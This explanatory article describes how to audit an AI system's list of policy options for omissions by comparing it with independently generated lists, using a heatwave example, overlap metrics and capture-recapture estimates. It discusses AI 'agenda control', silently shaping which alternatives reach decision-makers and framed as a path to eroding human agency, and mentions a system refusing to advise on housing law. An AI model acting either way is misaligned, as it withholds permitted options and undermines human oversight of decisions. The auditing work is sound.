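# Finding the options an AI system left out by comparing its list with independently generated ones

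## What an excluded option is and how a rival set can reveal it

People often ask an AI system for options before deciding what to do about a problem. The system gives them a set of options, or menu, and whoever has to decide usually picks from it. An option missing from the menu is unlikely to be adopted, however good it is. One way to look for missing options is to put the same question to other sources, such as a different model, a sample of the public or a panel of experts, and compare their answers with the menu. A set of options from a source that has not seen the menu is called a rival set. Few researchers have used this comparison to audit AI menus, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from related research on idea generation, decision analysis and optimisation.

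Suppose a city asks an AI system for ways to cut deaths during heatwaves and receives eight options: open cooling centres, plant street trees, paint roofs white, send warnings by text message, keep swimming pools open late, install drinking fountains, run an information campaign, and "support vulnerable residents". None is foolish, but the list leaves out a limit on how hot a landlord may let a rented flat become and a ban on cutting off a household's electricity during a heatwave.

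The example is invented, but cities do face the question. In August 2026, Atlanta's council unanimously told the mayor's office and other departments to write a heat safety plan, after criticism of the city's response to a hot spell around the Fourth of July (Kann, 2026, *Under fire, City Council tells mayor’s office to craft extreme heat plan*). *Athens, Barcelona and Stockholm advance climate action with AI* (Andrews, 2026) reports that cities also use AI in work on wildfires, extreme heat and the energy use of buildings. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has some 20,000 people, used ChatGPT to write laws and policies, according to *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026). That is drafting more than choosing between options, though a draft ordinance also settles much of what a council will discuss.

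An official who doubts one of the eight options can investigate it, for example by costing the cooling centres or checking whether text warnings have saved lives elsewhere. If the city adopts the option and it fails, that failure is also evidence. Neither check reveals the missing landlord rule, because no sentence in the menu is false and the city never tries the rule, so no result can show that it would have helped. People are also poor at noticing gaps unprompted, which Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) call omission neglect in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*. They add that people who do notice a gap often fill it by inference and become more confident as a result. Their subject is consumers judging products, so applying it to officials reading a policy menu is an extrapolation, though probably a small one.

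### Power over what gets proposed

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI. They called it agenda control, the power to influence an outcome by deciding which alternatives go forward. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who looked for power only in the decisions people made were missing a second kind, the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they named this nondecision-making and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

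The political scientist Robert Dahl found that a citizens' commission in New Haven had neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and he concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this record was equally consistent with a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. They also thought that a dominant group might be unaware of its dominance because nobody had ever seriously challenged it. An AI menu can likewise omit an option without anyone having meant it to.

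Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had turned the "nondecision" into a useful analytic tool, and that the term confused covert control with a general bias in how institutions work. Comparing lists partly answers the first objection, since an auditor can name and count the missing options. It doesn't answer the second, because a missing option looks the same whether a developer excluded it deliberately or the training data happened to be thin.

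In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer can gain by leaving something out in referendums on public spending. One body, the setter, makes a single proposal. Voters either accept it or keep the status quo, and nobody else may offer an alternative. The setter knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible.

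To put numbers on it, let the status quo be 0 and take one decisive voter whose ideal level of spending is 5, and who likes any other level less the further it lies from 5. This voter prefers a proposal x to the status quo whenever

|x − 5| < |0 − 5|, which means whenever 0 < x < 10.

So the setter proposes 9.9. The voter accepts because 9.9 is 4.9 away from their ideal, while the status quo is 5 away. A proposal of 5 would have easily beaten 9.9, but nobody was in a position to make it. The setter has not lied, and the record shows that the voter freely approved 9.9.

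The worse the fallback, the more the setter can gain. If the status quo is s, below 5, the setter can get almost 10 − s, which is almost 7 when s is 3 and almost 6 when s is 4. School levies in Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy fell back to a level of spending that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

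The model fits AI menus only in part. A city is better off than the voter in that it can ask the AI system for more options or think of its own, and the system may not want anything in the way a school board wants a larger budget. But the city is worse off in that an official reading the eight heat measures may never have heard of a limit on indoor temperatures, whereas the voter knows that 5 is possible and only lacks the means to propose it. For Romer and Rosenthal, the crucial feature of their process is that outsiders face "barriers to entry" when alternatives are drawn up, and collecting a rival set is a way to lower them.

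Asking the same source again may not be enough. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adjusting each to the result of the last vote, before voters who foresee where every vote will lead. In an example with four policies, three rounds and three voters, the setter starts from her least favourite policy and ends with her favourite, even though all three voters would rather have kept the starting policy. At each vote, a majority prefers the final policy that a "yes" will lead to over the one that a "no" will lead to. Given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority like better. We need not assume that a chatbot answering follow-up questions is strategic in this way, but the result is still a reason not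 to treat a long conversation with one source as a substitute for a second source.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) brought agenda control into the study of AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute. They distinguish three ways people could lose their hold on collective decisions. Humans may drop out of deciding roles, AI systems may gain deciding power themselves, or AI may exercise agenda control, which they define as "AI systems shaping which alternatives reach human decisionmakers", so that power consolidates in ways nobody intended. Their proposed metrics track the distribution, minimum size and membership of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a matter. These metrics would not show that a heat plan lacks a landlord rule. But they also call for evaluations that measure, among other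 things, when AI systems exercise agenda control, and comparing an AI system's list with rival sets is one possible way to do this.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms and practically invisible, because people would not know about the options an AI had excluded. He said that RAND was developing "agency audits" of new models. He also said he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so he lays out his own ideas before he asks it anything, which creates a very small rival set.

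### Four ways an option can be missing

For an audit, an excluded option is a feasible and relevant option that the system leaves out consistently, not just in one answer. The landlord rule could seem to be missing from the heat menu for several reasons. The system may never have generated it, or it may have drafted it and then filtered it out, because a ranking step kept only the best eight options or because the developer's instructions steer the system away from regulation. The system may have refused to suggest it, treating housing law as a subject it should not advise on. Or the rule may be in the menu, merged into "support vulnerable residents".

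Merging is the easiest of these to detect from outputs alone. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as the representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, and note that options form a hierarchy from the very abstract to the very specific. Someone planning a holiday first considers renting a cottage and only later whether to rent it in France or in Germany. An auditor who compares "support vulnerable residents" with a rival set's "cap indoor temperatures in rented flats" can see that the first might include the second. The auditor can then ask the system to spell out the vague item. If the temperature cap appears, merging is the likely explanation, although the request may also have prompted the system to think of the cap for the first time.

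An auditor can see a refusal when the system states it. If the system skips a topic without saying so, the auditor can ask about the missing option directly. If the system declines to discuss it, refusal is the best guess for why the option was missing.

Comparing outputs cannot distinguish an option the system never generated from one it generated and then dropped, because both are missing from the final text. If the landlord rule appears in 2 of 30 answers, the system can evidently produce it, but it may have either missed or dropped the rule in the other 28. A sensible reply to "would a limit on indoor temperatures help?" shows that the system can assess the rule once someone names it, but not whether it ever considered the rule unprompted. To find out more, the auditor needs drafts, logs, the developer's instructions or a record of the system's intermediate reasoning, and even that record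 may be incomplete. The difference hardly matters for the city's immediate purposes, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because changing a filter is a different job from getting the system to generate a wider range of options.

### The audit in steps

1. Fix the question and its constraints: the budget, the city's legal powers, the time available, the level of detail and the number of options. Every source gets the same wording. A menu limited to eight options has to omit a ninth, so the auditor should either ask everyone for eight or ask everyone for as many as they can think of.

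2. Sample the audited system repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. If the system lists an option in one answer out of ten on average, thirty independent answers will all lack it only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Thirty misses are therefore fair evidence that the system rarely or never offers that option for this wording. Some of the runs should use a reworded question, in case the gap depends on a phrase.

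3. Collect rival sets from sources that have not seen the menu, and lock them before anyone compares them with it.

4. Remove duplicates within each set. A panel that proposes cooling centres under five names has proposed them once.

5. Match the options across sets. This requires a matching rule, a test for deciding when two differently worded options count as the same, and a choice of granularity, meaning how finely to divide options before counting them. Under a coarse division "housing measures" is a single option. Under a fine one it may be twenty.

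6. Screen the options for feasibility and relevance. People can sincerely generate options that are impossible; the example in Kalis and colleagues is a plan to see a painting on a day when the museum turns out to be shut. The people who do the screening should not know which source proposed what, and the menu's own options should face the same screen. The options that survive form the reference set, against which the auditor scores the menu.

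7. Report the gaps. For each one, state how many samples of the audited system lacked the option, which rival sources listed it, and which of the four explanations remain possible. The simplest overall score is coverage, the share of the reference set that the menu contains.

In the heat example, the auditor has thirty answers from the system and four rival sets. The landlord rule appears in three of the rival sets but in none of the system's answers, and it passes the screen, so the auditor reports it as an excluded option. The ban on disconnections appears in nine of the thirty answers, so the system does offer it, and the city that received a menu without it was partly unlucky. One rival set proposes moving all elderly residents to the coast every July, and the screeners reject that option.

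Striking out options is also a form of agenda control. If the screeners work for the housing department and dislike the landlord rule, they can remove it as thoroughly as the AI system did. The auditor should therefore publish the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.

### What independence means here

In the simplest sense, a rival source is independent if it has not seen the menu. That independence is easy to lose. An expert who reads the eight options first will tend to propose additions to them. An expert who drafts an answer with the same chatbot, or a commercial planning tool built on the same model, in effect gives the auditor more output from the system being audited.

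Statistical independence is a stricter condition, which requires that a source's chance of missing an option not depend on whether the other sources miss it. Suppose each of three rival sources has a 40 per cent chance of missing the landlord rule. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. If they learned from the same documents and always miss the same things, the chance stays at 40 per cent, and the second and third sources add nothing. Real sources usually fall between these two cases. Two language models trained on much the same text may share blind spots, and so may the members of a panel drawn entirely from public health departments. If the audited system shares those blind spots too, the menu looks more complete than it is.

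### No complete list to check against

Nobody has an answer key for the question of what a city could do about heat deaths. Kalis and colleagues observe that at any moment a person could do an almost infinite number of things, such as buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. Most of these are irrelevant, but no procedure sorts through them all and returns every good one. The reference set therefore contains only the options that the rival sources thought of and the screeners accepted.

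An audit can therefore show that a menu is incomplete, but it can't prove that a menu is complete. When a rival set includes the landlord rule and the menu doesn't, the gap is real, and anyone can examine the rule and argue about its merits. When no rival set adds anything new, the menu may be complete, or every source may have missed the same option. For the same reason, a coverage score is relative to the reference set. A menu that contains 8 of the 10 options in a reference set has a coverage of 80 per cent. If another panel then adds 6 valid options that the menu lacks, coverage falls to 8 of 16, or 50 per cent, although the menu has not changed. Statistical methods can use the overlap between sets to estimate how many options all of them missed, but the estimates depend on how independent the sources were and how finely the auditor divided the options.

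## Scoring one option set against another

Suppose the heat audit produced a reference set of 20 options. They fall under six broad strategies, and the AI system's menu of eight contains seven of the 20.

| Broad strategy | In the menu | Missing from the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Cool streets and buildings | street trees; white roofs | shade at bus stops; lighter paving |
| Give people somewhere to cool down | cooling centres; late opening of pools; drinking fountains | free transport to cooling centres |
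| Warn and inform | text warnings; information campaign | a heat advice phone line |
| Make homes safer | none | limit on indoor temperature in rented flats; ban on disconnections; grants for shutters; loans of air conditioners |
| Check on people at risk | none | daily calls to old people living alone; visits by nurses; reviews of medicines |
| Protect workers | none | compulsory rest breaks outdoors; earlier shifts on building sites |

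The menu's eighth option, "support vulnerable residents", is too vague to match any of the 20.

Write M for the menu, R for the reference set, M ∩ R for the options in both, and |R| for the number of options in R. Then:

coverage = |M ∩ R| / |R| = 7/20 = 35 per cent

validity = |M ∩ R| / |M| = 7/8 = 87.5 per cent

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give these two formulas for checking whether a model presents the range of views that people hold on a contested question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had earlier proposed the same scores under their usual machine learning names, recall and precision. Their reference was the set of "reasonable" answers, meaning those with some supporting evidence or substantial public support. They admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable, and suggested polling people and setting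 a minimum level of support. For policy options, screening for feasibility and relevance is safer than polling, because a poll could eliminate a good measure that few people have heard of.

Novelty is the share of one set that has no match in another, so swapping the two sets can change the score. The novelty of the reference set relative to the menu is 13/20, or 65 per cent, which equals 1 minus coverage. Novelty is more useful for scoring a single rival set before pooling. If a panel proposes ten options and the menu contains four of them, the panel's novelty is 60 per cent. The other six aren't necessarily good, since ten absurd options would score 100 per cent if the menu contained none of them.

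A system can inflate its coverage by listing more options. Suppose it lists 60 instead of eight, of which 16 match the reference set and 44 are useless. Coverage rises from 35 to 80 per cent, but validity falls from 87.5 to 27 per cent, and an official has to find the 16 among the 60. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. The harmonic mean of the two scores, known as the F-score, would also detect the padding here, since it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But it doesn't show whether the problem is missing options or useless ones, so an auditor should report coverage and validity separately.

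Validity can also be low because the menu includes good options that every rival source missed. The screeners should check each unmatched option and add it to the reference set if it passes. Without this step, the system would lose marks for those good options.

### Deciding when two options match

The formulas take M ∩ R as given, but someone has to decide whether "open cooling centres" and "let people sit in air-conditioned libraries" are the same option. Comparing words is not enough. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", two correct answers to one question that score zero on word overlap. To match options, auditors can use human coders, a language model acting as judge, or the distance between text embeddings.

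Human coders can apply knowledge of the subject, for instance that a voluntary code for landlords and a legal limit are different policies, but they also disagree with each other. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had two people and two language models judge 600 pairs of texts for similarity. The four judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coders can reach a consensus by discussing their differences, but the auditor should still publish how often they disagreed beforehand, because the pairs they disagreed on could have been scored differently.

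A language model can judge thousands of pairs, and on some tasks it does about as well as a person. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared a model's judgements with those of three annotators on 40 pairs of research ideas. On most aspects of an idea, such as the problem or the approach, the model agreed with the annotators' majority at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The results were weaker in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), where the judge scored how far the five answers in a list shared a meaning. It gave exactly the experts' score for 66 of 100 lists and came within one point for 91. Neither test used policy options, so an auditor would need to run a similar check on the options at hand.

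The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a small judge differed from a much larger one by only 1.4 per cent on average, but it was usually the stricter of the two and tended to reject correct answers with unusual wording. In an audit, a judge like that would report omissions that never happened. For example, it might fail to match "make landlords keep flats cool" with the limit on indoor temperature. Asking a judge several times and accepting any "yes" has the opposite effect and hides real omissions. If a judge wrongly accepts a pair 10 per cent of the time, three independent attempts produce at least one wrong "yes" 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³).

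The third matching rule uses embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Auditors usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and count a pair as a match above some threshold. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but embeddings reflect a shared topic as well as a shared idea, so "Ban disconnections during heatwaves" and "allow disconnections during heatwaves" may well have similar embeddings.

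Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers to the same prompt express the same idea, as labelled by a language model. A pair that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yang and colleagues got better results on short texts. For suggested uses of a rope, their judges found clear similarity in 77 per cent of the pairs that the embeddings had matched and 23 per cent of the pairs that they had not. For events in Harry Potter fan fiction, the figures were only 32 and 11 per cent. Options in a menu are short, so the rope result is probably the better guide, but even there about a quarter of the matches and a quarter of the non-matches were wrong, which is too many to declare any particular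 option missing.

Matching errors can greatly inflate a coverage score. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, asked language models to list products for people who had requested advice online, and checked whether each list included a product that other users had mentioned in reply. Their coverage score is the share of requests with at least one such match. For headphones, automatic name matching found a match in GPT-5's lists for 34 of 49 requests. With the same lists, the number fell to 24 when they excluded products that the replies had mentioned but not endorsed, and to 15 when they also excluded matches that a blinded review could not confirm.

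That review examined 153 automatic matches from several models and rejected 69 of them. The reference sets also contained errors, and 71 of the 197 headphone entries were either not products or fragments of text. Automatic matching also missed valid choices. For one request, GPT-5.4 chose the Sony WH-1000XM2 all three times, and a reply had endorsed it, but the stored reference named only the later XM3. An auditor who relies on automatic matching should therefore check samples of both its matches and its rejections by hand.

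### How finely to divide the options

The heat menu covers 7 of 20 reference options (35 per cent) when scored by specific measure. It covers three of six (50 per cent) when scored by broad strategy, because a single matching option is enough to count a strategy as covered. A lenient coder might accept "support vulnerable residents" as a match for all three ways of checking on people at risk. Coverage would then be 10/20 by measure and 4/6 by strategy, but validity would be 8/8, because one menu option matches three reference options. When matches are not one to one, the auditor has to count reference options for coverage and menu options for validity.

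Dividing options more finely can also raise the score. If the auditor splits "open cooling centres" into five options by type of building and credits the menu with all five, coverage rises from 7/20 (35 per cent) to 11/24 (46 per cent), though the city is no better off. Wu and Bodhwani warn of the same effect when a system gives every perspective equal weight, because splitting one perspective in two increases its influence even if nobody has changed their mind.

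Hallak and colleagues found that looser matching rules doubled one Llama model's coverage for requests about computer hardware. Coverage was 11.3 per cent when a match required the same specific product under a strict comparison of names, and 22.6 per cent under looser rules that also accepted references to a product family.

Instructions to a judge can also set the granularity. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses two model judges to decide whether a generated research idea is the same as a published one. The looser judge requires the same research direction and type of contribution, among other things, and the stricter one also requires the same central object and defining mechanism. For the heat plan, the looser test might count "regulate rented housing" as a match for the landlord rule. The stricter test would require a limit on indoor temperature, but would count limits of 26 and 28 degrees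 as the same option.

No single level of detail is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that the models compared time to 37 different things. The most common by far was a river, but the models used it to make 49 different points. Whether these count as one idea or 49 depends on the purpose of the count. An auditor should choose the level of detail before seeing the menu and report the score at two or more levels. Some findings will hold at both levels, such as the absence here of any measure to make homes safer.

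### Distances instead of matches

With embeddings, the auditor can also skip the yes-or-no decision and measure how far each reference option lies from the menu. The nearest-neighbour distance of a reference option r is its distance to the closest option in the menu:

d(r, M) = the smallest distance between r and any option m in M.

A low average distance means the menu has something close to most of the reference options, while the largest distance identifies the reference option farthest from anything on the menu. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, calculated both distances from 200 student product ideas to growing pools of GPT-4o ideas. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and the largest fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Adding an idea to a pool can never increase either distance,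 so padding the menu can improve this score, just as it can improve coverage.

Yang and colleagues turn distances back into shares by drawing a neighbourhood of radius ε (epsilon) around each reference item:

geometric coverage = the share of reference items r with d(r, M) ≤ ε

in-boundary rate = the share of model outputs m with d(m, R) ≤ ε

The in-boundary rate, the share of the model's answers that lie near a human one, is the geometric counterpart of validity. In the paper's small example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's answers lie near both human lasso answers and the swing but miss the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers lie near a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3. The lasso counts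 twice towards coverage because two people suggested it, so coverage gives popular ideas extra weight unless duplicates are removed. This is awkward for an audit, where the interesting omissions may be options that only one source proposed.

The radius acts as a matching threshold, and the scores are just as sensitive to it. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each human answer to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour and set the radius ε to the median of those distances. At that radius, the models' coverage on the rope task averaged 40 per cent of what an equal-sized human sample achieved. The figure was 21 per cent with ε at the 25th percentile and 60 per cent at the 75th. A geometric score therefore means little by itself, though comparing two systems at the same radius can still be informative.

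Researchers on creativity often report a different number, the average similarity between all pairs of options within a set. This measures how spread out the set is. The calculation doesn't use the reference set, so it can't show what is missing. A menu with one option on trees, one on text messages and one on swimming pools is well spread but still lacks the landlord rule. Terwiesch and colleagues found that a pool of ideas from four companies' models was about as spread out as the students' ideas, but that alone doesn't show whether the pool contained the students' ideas.

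Spread can even increase with little change in the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The participation ratio, a measure of spread that estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. This count is uncertain because the labeller could not classify many of the stranger responses.

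### Weighting options by value

Plain coverage treats a missing drinking fountain and a missing landlord rule as equal losses. If the auditor can assign each reference option r a value v(r), then a weighted version is

weighted coverage = (sum of v(r) over the reference options in the menu) / (sum of v(r) over all reference options).

Suppose the screeners give the landlord rule 30 points, the ban on disconnections 20, the nurses' visits 12, each of the seven options in the menu 4, and each of the remaining ten, trivial options 1. The total is 100, so the menu's weighted coverage is 28 per cent. Adding the landlord rule raises plain coverage from 35 to 40 per cent and weighted coverage to 58 per cent. Adding the ten trivial options instead raises plain coverage to 85 per cent, but weighted coverage to only 38 per cent.

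Adding up points assumes that the city might adopt everything on the list and that each option works equally well without the others. If the city will adopt only one option, a better measure of the loss is the value of the best option in the reference set minus that of the best option in the menu, which is 30 − 4 = 26 points. Terwiesch and colleagues take a similar view of product development, where a company can throw away its bad ideas and success depends on the best one.

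They also provide evidence that a gap in numbers can exaggerate a gap in value. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less willing potential customers were to buy the product, so many of the ideas the AI missed were ones customers didn't much want. But these were products for students costing under $50, and willingness to buy is a poor guide to the merit of a public health measure, which may be unpopular with the people who would have to pay for it. Weights also reflect the opinions of whoever assigns them, and both people and models can misjudge merit, so the unweighted score and the full list of gaps should appear alongside the weighted score.

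### Exclusion or bad luck

Thirty answers without the landlord rule are fair evidence that the system rarely offers it, and a simple formula turns any such run of misses into an upper limit. Suppose the rule has probability p of appearing in any one menu. The chance that n independent menus all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

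(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the rule is absent from 100 menus, its probability of appearing is at most about 3 per cent. The limit is about 10 per cent for 30 menus and 1 per cent for 300. For a single menu, the exact formula gives a limit of 95 per cent, so one menu provides almost no information. The confidence level means that if the true probability were above the limit, a run of misses this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

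The limit never reaches zero, so the auditor has to decide how rarely an option must appear to count as excluded. A 3 per cent chance of seeing an option is hardly different from no chance for a city that asks once, but if a thousand cities ask, about 30 of them would see it.

The 3/n limit on a missing option's probability often needs two corrections. The heat menu lacks 13 options, and with that many separate limits there is a fair chance that at least one is wrong. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 13 at once, the auditor can replace 0.05 with 0.05/13, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 5.6/n. Matching errors also raise the limit. If the judge recognises the landlord rule only half the times it appears, the upper limit on its probability after 100 apparent misses is about 6 per cent instead of 3.

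The limit applies only to the model version and the wording that the auditor sampled.

### List length and wording

A menu of eight can't cover more than 8 of 20 options if each menu option matches at most one reference option. The ceiling is 40 per cent, so the heat menu's 35 per cent is close to the best possible score. More generally, when the matches are one to one,

coverage = validity × |M| / |R|,

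so with the length fixed in advance, coverage says nothing that validity doesn't already say. The auditor can learn more by counting how often each reference option appears across many menus, or by asking for longer lists.

Hallak and colleagues measured the effect of list length by merging three lists from a Llama model. A product that users had mentioned was among the first 10 entries for 59.6 per cent of car requests and among the first 40 for 76.6 per cent. For headphones, the figures were 49.0 and 57.1 per cent, so length accounts for only part of that gap. They suggest that a product may also be missing because the model has no information about it, links it too weakly to the request, or rates it as unsuitable. In 28 of 69 cases where the main reference car was missing, including the user's request had made the model more likely to produce the car's name, but not likely enough to list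 it.

A cap on length can also discard options that the system has already produced. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studies models that draft grading criteria for due-diligence tasks. The full pool of drafted criteria covered 87.6 per cent of the reference criteria. Keeping only the top 60 items, ranked without access to the reference criteria, reduced coverage to 34.9 per cent, although a different choice of 60 would have kept it at 87.6 per cent. The remedy in such a case is a longer list or a better ranking.

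The options a model gives depend partly on whether it answers with a list. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for one metaphor about time, but 132 of the 750 responses offered several. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in those 132 responses. Wording also affected the answers. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 per cent of the classifiable responses to the plain prompt, but about 35 per cent when the prompt asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. If the model omits the landlord rule when asked for "ways to cut heat deaths" but includes it when asked for "laws that would cut heat deaths", the wording of the city's question partly explains the omission.

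### What to compare a score with

An overlap score is hard to interpret without a null comparison, which is the score expected from a source with no tendency to exclude anything. For example, we can't say whether 35 per cent coverage is bad until we know that expected score.

A natural choice is an equal-sized sample of people. In the heat audit, four groups of officials could each propose eight options under the same instructions. If their sets cover 34 per cent on average, the menu's total is ordinary. Each set has to be scored against a reference set built without its own contributions, because otherwise a group's ideas would be matched with themselves. The sizes must be equal because larger sets cover more. Yang and colleagues follow this design, randomly dividing human answers into a reference sample and a held-out sample as large as the model's, and even the held-out people miss about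 a tenth of the reference answers. However, a system with an ordinary total may still exclude a particular option. For example, the landlord rule could be missing from all 100 of its menus while three of the four groups propose it.

Repeated runs of the same system provide a different baseline, which shows how much variation comes from sampling alone. The auditor can split 200 menus into two batches of 100 and compare them. If the batches share 62 per cent of their options, and a batch from a rival model shares 60 per cent with each of them, the auditor has little reason to think that the two models offer different options. This baseline can't reveal an option that the system always omits, because both batches will lack it.

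Scores based on embeddings need a third kind of null, made of answers to the same question that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise earlier research for comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard that almost any two relevant answers will beat. Different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7. An auditor who used the same embedding model and counted everything above 0.7 as a match would accept roughly half of such pairs and credit the menu with options it lacks. Before scoring the lists, the auditor should therefore compare pairs of plainly different heat measures, such as street trees and white roofs, and set the threshold above most of their similarity scores.

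## Estimating how many options no set contains

An auditor can also use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many good options are missing from all of them. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch carry marks, the lake probably holds few fish that haven't been caught. In an audit, each source's list corresponds to a catch, and an option on two lists corresponds to a fish caught twice.

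### Two sets

Suppose two sources answer the heat question independently. One lists n₁ options, the other lists n₂, and m options appear in both sets. Let N be the unknown number of options that the sources could have listed. If every option is equally likely to turn up, the second set is a fair sample of all N. The share of the second set that the first source also found should then be about the same as the share of all N that the first source found:

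m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For sets of 10 and 12 options that share 6, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 10 × 12 / 6 = 20 options in all. The two sets contain 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 different options, so about 4 are missing from both.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the formula to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. They wanted to use it on literature searches, in which two people go through the same references and each overlooks some relevant papers. They point out two cases in which it fails. If the sets share nothing, the formula divides by zero. If one set contains all of the other, the formula gives an estimate of zero missing papers, although both searchers may have overlooked the same papers.

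The formula also gives no sign of its own precision. Webster and Kemp treat every possible total as equally likely beforehand and calculate how many items two searchers will have missed on average, given the overlap. When the auditor fixes the lengths of the sets in advance, the average is

(n₁ − m + 1) × (n₂ − m + 1) / (m − 2) = 5 × 7 / 4 = 8.75,

with a standard deviation of 8.5. When each source lists everything it can think of, their approximation divides by m instead of m − 2, which gives 5.8 with a standard deviation of 5.3. Both averages are above 4 because the number missed can't fall below zero but could be very large. Chapman's older correction, which is in wide use, gives only 3.4, and Webster and Kemp show that it is always below their average for sets of fixed length. With sets this small, an auditor can say that some options are probably missing, but not whether there are three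 or fifteen.

### Sources that think alike

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, but two language models trained on much the same text are not. Suppose there are 40 feasible and relevant options. Independent sets of 10 and 12 would share 10 × 12 / 40 = 3 of them on average, and with an overlap of 3 the formula gives the correct total. But if both models favour cooling centres, street trees and text warnings, their sets may share 6. The auditor would then again calculate 10 × 12 / 6 = 20, half the true total.

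Doubling the overlap has halved the estimated total and caused an even larger error in the number of missing options. The auditor reports that 4 options are missing from both sets and that the sets together contain 80 per cent of the options. The true figures are 24 and 40 per cent. Chance probably doesn't explain an overlap this large, since independent sets of these sizes would share six or more of 40 options only about 3 per cent of the time.

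Dependence can also raise the estimate. If an expert reads the menu first and then suggests only additions, the two sets share no options and the formula gives an infinite estimate. The estimate also rises, though by less, if two panels divide the subject between them, with one covering buildings and the other health services.

An auditor can't tell from two sets alone whether their sources are independent, but a third set can help. Suppose a panel of tenants and nurses also lists 12 options and shares only 3 with the first model's set. Those two sets give an estimate of 40, twice the figure from the two models, so the auditor has reason to suspect that the models tend to list the same options. But this evidence is weak, because an estimate based on an overlap of 3 is very imprecise. Webster and Kemp's formula for the standard deviation with sets of fixed length can't be used here, since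 it only works when the overlap is above 3. The panel may also specialise in options that the models rarely list, which would make 40 too high.

### More than two sources

With several sources, the auditor can count how many sets each option appears in. Let f₁ be the number of options that appear in exactly one set and f₂ the number that appear in exactly two. Suppose six rival sources each list eight options, and all 48 listings pass the screen. After matching, there are 24 different options. Twelve appear in one set, five in two, and seven in three or more, so f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 5.

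The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of the number of unseen options that uses only these two counts:

unseen options ≈ f₁² / (2f₂) = 144 / 10 = 14.4.

The plain formula tends to overshoot in small samples and fails when f₂ is zero, so auditors should use the version with a bias correction:

unseen options ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 132 / 12 = 11.

The estimated total is then 24 + 11 = 35. When the data are k lists, each without repeats, ecologists also multiply the unseen part by (k − 1)/k, which here reduces 11 to about 9. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the examples below omit it.

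The formula ignores the seven common options because they reveal little about the rare ones. If many options have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the sources are still producing new ones. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the estimate to music, describes its main advantage as requiring no assumption about how common the different items are.

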